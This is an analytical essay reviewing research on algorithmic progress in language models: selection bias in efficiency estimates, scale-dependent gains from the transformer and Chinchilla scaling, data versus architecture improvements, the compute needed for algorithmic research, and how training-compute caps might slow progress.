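The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that the quality of algorithms differs between laboratories, and that each laboratory decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. This could bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the benefit of the algorithms to the data and underestimates progress. If instead companies with excellent algorithms can beat their rivals with modest datasets, while weaker companies compensate with more data, the fit underestimates the benefit of data and overestimates progress.

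The second error might be very large. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, the exponent for the benefit of more data, at about 0.37, while the statistical fit gave about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, the estimate could be nine times too high. Compute requirements would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, an improvement of only 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributes the difference to the size of the models in its dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using that study's dataset sizes and dates. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the method estimated 16.5% if data and hidden algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5.

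Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that laboratories are equally efficient. They fitted a formula to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. They estimated that Microsoft was 60 times as efficient as small developers, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Even models from the same developer often differed in efficiency by a factor of 40. Whitfill is therefore clearly right about the assumption, but the progress that all developers shared was still 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. That is a little over 3× a year, much closer to the original estimate than to 12%.

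This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a fixed allowance for each company cannot correct for a company changing its spending because its algorithms have improved. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, but these would be expensive with large models.

### What the compute figures leave out

Microsoft's sixtyfold advantage may be largely due to distillation and synthetic data. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the larger models' compute, which makes the small model look very efficient. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, although companies don't always disclose how they made their training data.

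They belong in an estimate of how much computing power others need to copy an existing model, but not in an estimate of how fast the best models can improve, because a company trying to surpass the best model has no better model to learn from.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the tests. A newer model may then match an older one's score with a tenth of the compute and still be worse at real work. Anson Ho lowers his estimate only slightly for this, because models that improve on tests seem to improve somewhat at other tasks too.

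Post-training biases estimates of algorithmic progress in both directions. Studies that measure how well a model predicts text underestimate progress because they miss most of what post-training achieves. Studies that use test scores capture those gains but often leave out the compute used for post-training, because companies publish very little about it. This leads them to overestimate progress, and the error grows as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use extra compute at inference to reach their scores, which figures for training compute don't include.

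Nobody has a good measurement of progress in post-training. Epoch AI found that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it.

### Byrnes's case for much slower progress

Byrnes, who thinks that LLMs lack a core idea, also thinks that their algorithms have improved much less than these numbers suggest. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that three estimates describe different things, though they seem to confirm one another independently: Epoch AI's halving every eight months, a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the 3× for inference. He estimates that the core learning algorithm alone (the network design and the procedure that adjusts its weights) has improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or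 about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it.

Byrnes explains Epoch AI's higher figure with a thought experiment in which everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of their training runs. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so by 2025 it might be ten times larger than in 2018. Epoch AI's method would count this as tenfold algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved an algorithm in those seven years. A commenter doubted this, because the dataset contains many models from after 2018, of various sizes and dates, and if newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. Byrnes replied that everybody agrees newer models are better, and that the argument is over how much. Ho largely accepts the point about scale.

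Amodei's figure of 4× a year would compound to 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that some gains are being counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40% because the chips are hard to coordinate. Its engineers then restore the share to 60% and record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, even though the company has already counted the new chips at full value. Another commenter supplied figures consistent with this. From 2019 to 2025, published large training runs consistently used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, so most of this engineering had only kept pace with larger clusters. Others replied that Amodei meant the current rate, which could be faster than in earlier years. Scher agreed that catch-up progress seems to have accelerated.

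The evidence for Byrnes's low figure was also incomplete. He relied heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and a commenter listed fifteen techniques from recent Chinese models that the study hadn't tested. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, may by itself halve the compute needed. Hans Gundlach, who led the study, confirmed that it covered only innovations up to the first half of 2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

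Two comparisons with GPT-2 suggest that algorithms improve fairly slowly at small scale. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while the program nanochat can now produce a model of similar ability for $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a 100-fold reduction over seven years, or 1.9× a year. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, studied a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. He found progress of 1.6× a year with the data held fixed, and about 2.2× with better data included. The contest is unusually well documented, but it can't show innovations that help only at large scale, and some of the winning techniques probably wouldn't work in bigger models.

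Much of the disagreement comes from what each person counts as algorithmic progress. Byrnes excludes better data and reinforcement learning because he doesn't regard them as improvements to the core algorithm, though he considers them important. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning should count, because it lets a much smaller model match a larger one. The commenter's wider definition is the right one for estimating how small a cluster could train a dangerous model, because a group with modest hardware benefits just as much from a better dataset as from a better optimiser. On that definition, a severalfold improvement each year still looks more likely than 30%, although nobody can confidently distinguish 3× from 10×.

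### Catching up and moving the frontier

The cheapest-model method measures only catch-up progress. Frontier progress is much harder to observe, because working out how much of a new record is due to better algorithms requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to set it, and nobody pays for that training run.

Catch-up progress should be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and may be able to distil the leader's model. Mertens and colleagues found results consistent with this. They looked at a modest score, 15% on a difficult test of general knowledge after correcting for guesses, which a model first reached in January 2023. Among major developers, the compute needed for that score fell 50-fold during the study, from about 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly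 8,000. If these reductions took two years, they amount to about 7× and 90× a year.

At the frontier, by contrast, the same researchers attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute. They estimate that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. That increase looks too large. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷, far more than outside estimates of the largest runs at the time. If compute rose by less, more of the improvement would be due to algorithms.

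GPT-5 also suggests that algorithms can advance the frontier without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 set a new record, scoring 2.65 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With their average value of k, a developer using fixed methods would need about 28 times as much training compute to gain that much. Some of the improvement came from longer reasoning at inference, so not all of it reflects a saving in training compute.

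Suppose that the first dangerous system requires a thousand times the effective compute of today's best model, and that training compute keeps growing 5× a year. With no frontier progress, a developer would reach that level in 4.3 years. With frontier progress of 3× a year, effective compute would grow 15× a year, and the developer would reach it in about 2.5 years. With frontier progress of 10× a year, it would take 1.8 years.

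Once the system exists, reducing the compute needed to train it by a factor of 1,000 would take 6.3 years with catch-up progress of 3× a year, three years at 10×, and 1.7 years at 60×. During that time, developers without a large cluster could not train the system from scratch, but they could still steal a copy of the finished model.

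## Where the efficiency gains came from

If training runs stopped growing, the compute needed for a given capability might or might not keep falling, depending on what has made it fall so far. The usual explanation is a steady supply of new ideas, each of which saves a little more compute. Two other explanations fit the same measurements. A few old ideas may have become more valuable as companies trained larger models, or developers may have trained much the same models on better data.

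### Removing one improvement at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tries to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the long-run trend implies. The researchers began with ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

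| Newer component | Older one | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the weights | SGD, a simpler procedure | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

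These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the individual results gave a predicted efficiency loss of 3.55× for reverting four components, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the loss was 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing one component at a time therefore exaggerates how much each one contributed.

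Even replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer improved efficiency by only 7.9× at this scale. For changes that the team could not easily test, published estimates suggest further gains of perhaps 2× from mixture-of-experts designs (which run only a few of their many sub-networks on each token), 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3× from better data. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

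### Two lines with different slopes

Scale could explain the missing factor. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each architecture improved with more compute.

On a graph of error against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, each type of network gives a straight line that slopes downward. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given level of error is the transformer's efficiency gain. The transformer's line is steeper, so the gain increases as compute grows.

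In symbols, the error above the unavoidable minimum is A × C^(−a) for an LSTM and B × C^(−b) for a transformer, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a) FLOP. Dividing by C gives

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1).

The fitted slopes were a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, so the gain grows as C^0.39, where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4, with no change to its design. The researchers estimated the gain at about 77× for the training runs of 2017, the year Google introduced the transformer. The fitted lines for the old and new versions of the transformer, by contrast, were nearly parallel.

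The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published scaling laws implying that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The difference between the two rules matters more at larger scales. By the formula in Gundlach's study, following the Chinchilla rule improved efficiency by only 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 3.7× at 10²² and about 100× at 10²⁶. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

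Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach's team reconstructed a total gain of

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

Because the gains multiply, credit is fairly divided by logarithms, and on that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. All the changes that help equally at every scale combine to less than a tenfold gain. Both kinds of change together fall short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. That gap might be due to better data, smaller innovations that the team did not test, or errors in the slopes.

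A developer with a small compute budget would have gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency by only 20×, less than the researchers' estimate of 32× for hardware improvements over ten years.

### Progress relative to what

When lines have different slopes, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the reference. Suppose a company settles on a mixture-of-experts transformer and trains the same design every year with more compute. Gundlach's team treats this design as twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale. The company's algorithms make no progress from year to year when compared with the ordinary transformer, but improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. Both figures are correct, but only the first shows whether the company has learned anything new.

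A forecaster can't simply extend an efficiency trend measured against a method from 2012. The trend could continue for years without anyone improving on the methods companies already use, and it would stop if training runs stopped growing.

The problem is smaller when the reference is recent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so scale has little time to inflate the result. Based on the slopes above, if training compute grows fivefold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 87% in a year but only 17% in three months. Companies' internal figures may therefore be much better evidence of new ideas than the long historical trend, although companies rarely publish them.

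### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The 3,360× estimate comes from very small experiments. The whole final set took three days on eight chips of a 2017 model. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the line from there by a factor of 100,000. If the lines were held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the difference between their slopes were a quarter smaller, the total gain would be 485×. If the difference were a quarter larger, the gain would be 35,860×.

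An earlier version of the study, which Epoch AI and others discussed, gave an estimate of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, while the revised slopes would give roughly 7,000×. The estimate may also depend on tuning, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. A carefully tuned LSTM might have a steeper scaling slope.

The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant the team tried, so the study is much better evidence about which kind of innovation mattered than about how large the gain was. However, it measures only how well models predict a fixed collection of text.

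Other research suggests that the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also depends on scale, which would make scale even more important. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that their advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute, and predicted an advantage of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. Gundlach's team assumed 2×.

Other methods lose their advantage as models grow. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compared procedures for adjusting a model's weights and found that Muon's lead over the standard one shrinks at larger scales. The lead of the study's own procedure, ADANA, also shrank with scale when one of its settings was 0.75, but grew when that setting was 0.85. A method's gain in a small test is therefore not reliable evidence that the gain will carry over to a large model.

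### What helps a small model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked which innovations would still be available to somebody with little computing power. From published results, they classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and two methods that simplify the transformer's attention mechanism as dependent on compute. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. They classed layer normalisation (which rescales signals), rotary encoding and FlashAttention (which organises the same arithmetic to run faster on a chip) as independent of compute.

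They then tested most of these changes on two small versions of GPT-2. The table gives the efficiency gain over an unmodified model, so a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
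| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The two attention methods hurt the smaller model and roughly broke even in the larger one, as the researchers expected. But the supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half of their combined gain when the model doubled in size, which doesn't fit that label very well. The experiment tested only two sizes and stopped training at a twelfth of the usual length, so it can't show whether the decline would continue. It also never reached a scale at which the compute-dependent methods gave a gain, so the evidence that they help large models comes entirely from other researchers' work.

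Sanderson and colleagues estimate much larger gains from compute-dependent innovations (20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts designs) than from compute-independent ones (about 1.7× each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding). Henry Josephson, a co-author, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. His example of progress under hardware limits is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek had restricted access to advanced chips, but the methods that helped it most were ones that work best at scale.

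This pattern makes an older claim more precise. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton wrote that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. But within a few years computation becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. On the two-line graph, the line for hand-built methods starts low and slopes gently, and the steeper line for general methods eventually crosses it.

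Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about which ideas last, though people sometimes take it to mean that ideas don't matter. The transformer was an idea, and if the extrapolation is right, an LSTM would have needed thousands of times more compute to match the transformers of 2023.

### The case for better data

Gundlach's team trained every model on the same text, so the experiments could not detect gains from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks those gains account for most recent progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 is vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their designs are practically the same. He thinks most of the difference comes from training Qwen3 on huge amounts of text written to teach mathematics, programming and factual questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Companies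 also buy material written by experts. Millidge estimates that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

Some of the efficiency gains come from training models on data that targets the skills being tested. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than newer models, but nobody tests for that. Targeted data makes a model efficient at the skills its developers chose, so these gains are weaker evidence of how soon a small group could produce a skill for which no such data exists.

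Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed. Patel and Han published a very similar experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public data set. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest data set, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest, UltraFineWeb, uses a trained filter to select pages from a scrape of the whole web that are predicted to improve a model.

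Researchers trained models on different combinations of data and training recipes, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. A model's error on one text can't be compared with another model's error on a different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had increased efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes had increased it 3.7-fold.

The recipe and the data have largely separate effects on test scores, since adding one number for each explains 88% of the variation. But their efficiency gains don't multiply. The newest recipe and newest data together improved efficiency over the oldest pair by 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give 44×.

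Byrnes had guessed at a similar division a few months earlier. Training a GPT-2-level model had become roughly 100 times cheaper, beyond the savings from cheaper hardware, and he attributed a factor of 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to making the program run faster on its chips.

### Would the data gains survive at scale?

One H100 could perform 10¹⁹ FLOP in about three hours, and the largest training runs of 2025 were some ten million times bigger. Patel and Han expect both of their numbers to change with scale. Selecting data carefully helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. Many changes to the model matter mainly in large runs, which would otherwise break down partway through or run out of memory. Patel and Han think work on model design has been valuable mainly because it made more computing power usable, which an efficiency figure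 at a fixed small scale can't show.

Experiments on filtering support the first of these expectations. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text produced the worst models when compute was low, but the best when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words shuffled into random order.

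The reason is probably that a strict filter keeps so little of the text, perhaps 2%, that a long training run has to repeat the same pages many times and learns less on each pass. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had found the same effect in models that match images with captions. Its filter kept about a tenth of the data, and the advantage had disappeared by the time the model had seen each example around 32 times.

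Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data may be best from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute of the largest runs of 2025, so filters should remain useful for several years. But their advantage is likely to shrink as training runs grow, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably overstates the importance of filtering for the largest models.

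It could also understate the importance of data as a whole. Patel and Han mostly tested different selections from the same web pages. They left out text written by other models, material from paid experts, and the practice tasks that companies use for reinforcement learning, where most of the recent spending on data has gone.

Patel and Han's results are compatible with those of Gundlach's team because Patel and Han's analysis starts in 2019, when the transformer was already in use. Both found modest gains from later changes to the transformer's design. If both are right, the transformer was a very large architectural change whose value grew with scale, and in the years that followed, better data contributed more than better designs.

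### Progress after pre-training

All these experiments concern pre-training, but for some of the period the important changes were elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI published the error of 13 of its models, measured after pre-training on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. The error alone can't show whether larger runs, better data or better methods caused the faster fall.

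Nobody knows how much the gains from post-training depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that they probably do depend on it, because a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning until it sometimes succeeds, and small models reach their limit much earlier than large ones. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. Better data can explain that improvement, but a method whose value rises with compute can't.

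### What a limit on training runs would slow

If gains depend on scale, a limit on training compute also limits algorithmic progress. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. Forethought replies that part of this fall happened only because training runs were growing. Using the earlier version of Gundlach's study, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at constant compute came from the switch to the transformer, which was a one-time change. If so, a cap would stay effective for longer than its supporters fear, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

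This argument works well for the long trend from 2012 to 2023, but it doesn't explain the rapid catch-up since then. Mertens and colleagues found that major developers cut the compute needed for a fixed test score 50-fold in about two years, when all of them already used transformers. A method whose advantage grows with compute helps less as developers move to smaller training runs, so scale can't have caused that reduction. Better data, distillation and newer methods are more likely causes, and a cap would not remove them.

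Gains from better data also spread easily. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that a competitor can copy the benefits of a company's good data by collecting answers from its public model, but can't copy its training tricks that way. He thinks this is why openly available models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. If governments stopped all larger training runs, smaller developers could still train on answers from existing models, but would have no stronger models to learn from.

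Developing a new architecture might not require a large cluster, at least at first. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which one H100 could do in under an hour. It matched the best earlier English-to-French translation system, which had used more than 20 times as much compute. The transformer, the innovation that gained most from scale, was therefore already clearly better at a scale too small for any cap to restrict. Other compute-dependent methods, such as sparse attention, look useless or harmful in small tests, and a researcher with few chips would probably reject them. A cap would therefore prevent some discoveries and reduce the immediate value of others, but a small group could still find an innovation as important as the transformer and wait for a chance to use it.

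The opposite policy, which lets training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research, looks harder to sustain. Forethought discusses a plan called *AI 2040*, under which the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. As compute increases, a scale-dependent method's advantage over the alternatives grows, so it takes less skill to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at current scales, and somebody would soon discover it by accident.

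## How much computing power algorithmic research itself needs

A cap on computing power would restrict both the training of large models and the experiments researchers use to test new methods. How much this would slow algorithmic progress depends on how big the experiments have to be and whether more or better researchers could make up for running fewer experiments.

### Adding up the experiments behind 36 innovations

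Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he calculated the total training compute of all the models in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, all on one machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in about 11 hours.

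Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need many chips but few operations. A new way of splitting a model across chips leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so engineers can check it with a short test on a large cluster instead of training a whole model. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly for this reason.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the experiments | Chips, in H100 equivalents |
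|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.08 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 |
| PTD-P, a way of splitting training across chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown |

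Among the innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3-fold a year, so the growth came from higher spending on experiments as well as cheaper chips. The largest training runs grew faster, at about fivefold a year, so the published experiments became smaller relative to the models they helped to improve.

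### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Of these, 21 used less compute than GPT-2's training, which took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, which fit in one server. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also doubts that American export controls on chips slow algorithmic research in rival countries much, because those countries probably already have enough chips for it.

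The GPT-2 cap would have allowed 13 of the 15 innovations from before 2022 but none of the eight from 2024, the largest of which used 200 times the compute limit. If recent innovations really need experiments that large, the cap would be far more effective today than the overall figure of one half suggests.

Algorithmic research may need less computing power than researchers now use for it. Barnett measured what researchers used when chips were plentiful, and researchers under a cap would run smaller tests and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small systems. If the trend continues, then by 2028 the median innovation, among those whose compute can be measured, will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and the median hardware used will be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress,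 though they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The limit of eight H100s is less restrictive than it looks, because a team could run its experiments for longer. At full speed, eight H100s would match GPT-2's training compute in three days and reach 10²³ FLOP in five months. Many of the innovations that clearly exceeded the limit were ways of coordinating large clusters, which a team with only eight chips could not use. But Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, including six of the seven that took more than 10²³ FLOP, so the hardware count covers little of the research that used the most compute.

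### What the catalogue leaves out

The catalogue contains only ideas that worked. Suppose that for every success, researchers also tested nine ideas that failed, each with an equally large experiment. Each innovation would then have required ten times as much computing power as Barnett's figure, and 15 of the 36 would still fit under the GPT-2 cap. Failed experiments alone therefore do not overturn his result, at least for the older innovations.

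A more important omission may be the computing power used to check that an idea works in large models. Many of the papers tested a method only in small models, and other people did the larger tests later. Barnett's catalogue shows the computing power for both stages in one case, training a model to fill in a gap in the middle of a text. The original research used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check the method for itself. Barnett also leaves out the earlier work each paper built on, post-training, and unpublished research at closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

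Those laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90% on training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for Ai2's OLMo 3 models are similar. With that 90%, OpenAI could have repeated all its final runs nine times at full size, or 900 times at a hundredth of the size. A company probably wouldn't use so much compute if it could learn most of what it wanted to know from experiments on a single server. But outsiders don't know what the 90% consists of, and some of it may have little to do with new algorithms.

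### Ideas that stop working in larger models

Researchers at AI laboratories say algorithmic research needs so much computing power partly because small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, describes many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Anson Ho, who quotes Paino for Epoch AI, adds that a small test would probably have rejected some good ideas. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, or training it to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. People could think of these methods while models were small, but they needed large models to find out how valuable the methods were.

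This would explain how Barnett's figures can be so low when the companies' spending is so high. Thinking of a method and showing that it helps a small model may take little compute, while finding out which of a hundred such methods will help a frontier model takes a lot. Under a cap, researchers would still have plenty of candidates but would be worse at choosing among them. We can't tell from Paino's remark how often promising ideas fail. If half of them work, a developer can adopt them all and accept some losses, but if only one in fifty does, large tests are essential.

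Better predictions from small experiments could reduce the need for large tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that developers can already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models, and that further research might improve the method. The history of those laws offers evidence both for and against the need for large tests. OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong for large models, and DeepMind used 10²³ FLOP of experiments, about 50 times GPT-2's training compute, to correct it. But the corrected rule helped other developers plan much larger runs without repeating the work.

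### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Suppose that a government freezes the supply of chips for experiments but the number of researchers keeps growing, perhaps because AI systems start doing the work. The formula that Whitfill and Wu use for research effort shows what would happen. Set research labour L and experiment compute K to 1 at today's level. The pace of research is then

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

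where a is the weight on labour. A ρ above 0 makes labour and compute substitutes, and a ρ below 0 makes them complements, so that a shortage of either holds back the whole process.

Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because it is 1 divided by an ever larger number. Only the compute term remains, and the pace of research approaches a ceiling:

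Y → (1 − a)^(1/ρ).

With equal weights (a = 0.5) and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7. Even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only 5.7 times as fast as today. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵ = 32. This table shows how quickly the pace approaches the ceiling:

| ρ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
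| −0.4 | 1.38× | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 1.40× | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1.41× | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |

The value of ρ hardly matters for small increases in labour but matters greatly for large ones. If a company doubled its research staff, it would have to distinguish a 38% speed-up from a 41% one to learn whether adding staff can speed up research by a factor of at most 5.7 or without limit.

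The ceiling also depends on the weights, and equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of what an AI company spends on research. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending reflects how much a small increase in that input would raise output, so compute's weight at today's level should be about two-thirds. The ceilings then fall to 1.5^2.5 ≈ 2.8 for ρ = −0.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 for ρ = −0.2. Even with ρ = 0, ten times the labour would speed up research only 2.2-fold, compared with 3.2-fold when the weights are equal.

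### Epoch AI and Forethought on the bottleneck

Epoch AI and Forethought have argued over the value of ρ because it affects the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without new chips. In an earlier analysis, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI treated labour as the only input to research, but warned that this would overstate the chance of an explosion if research also depended on experiments.

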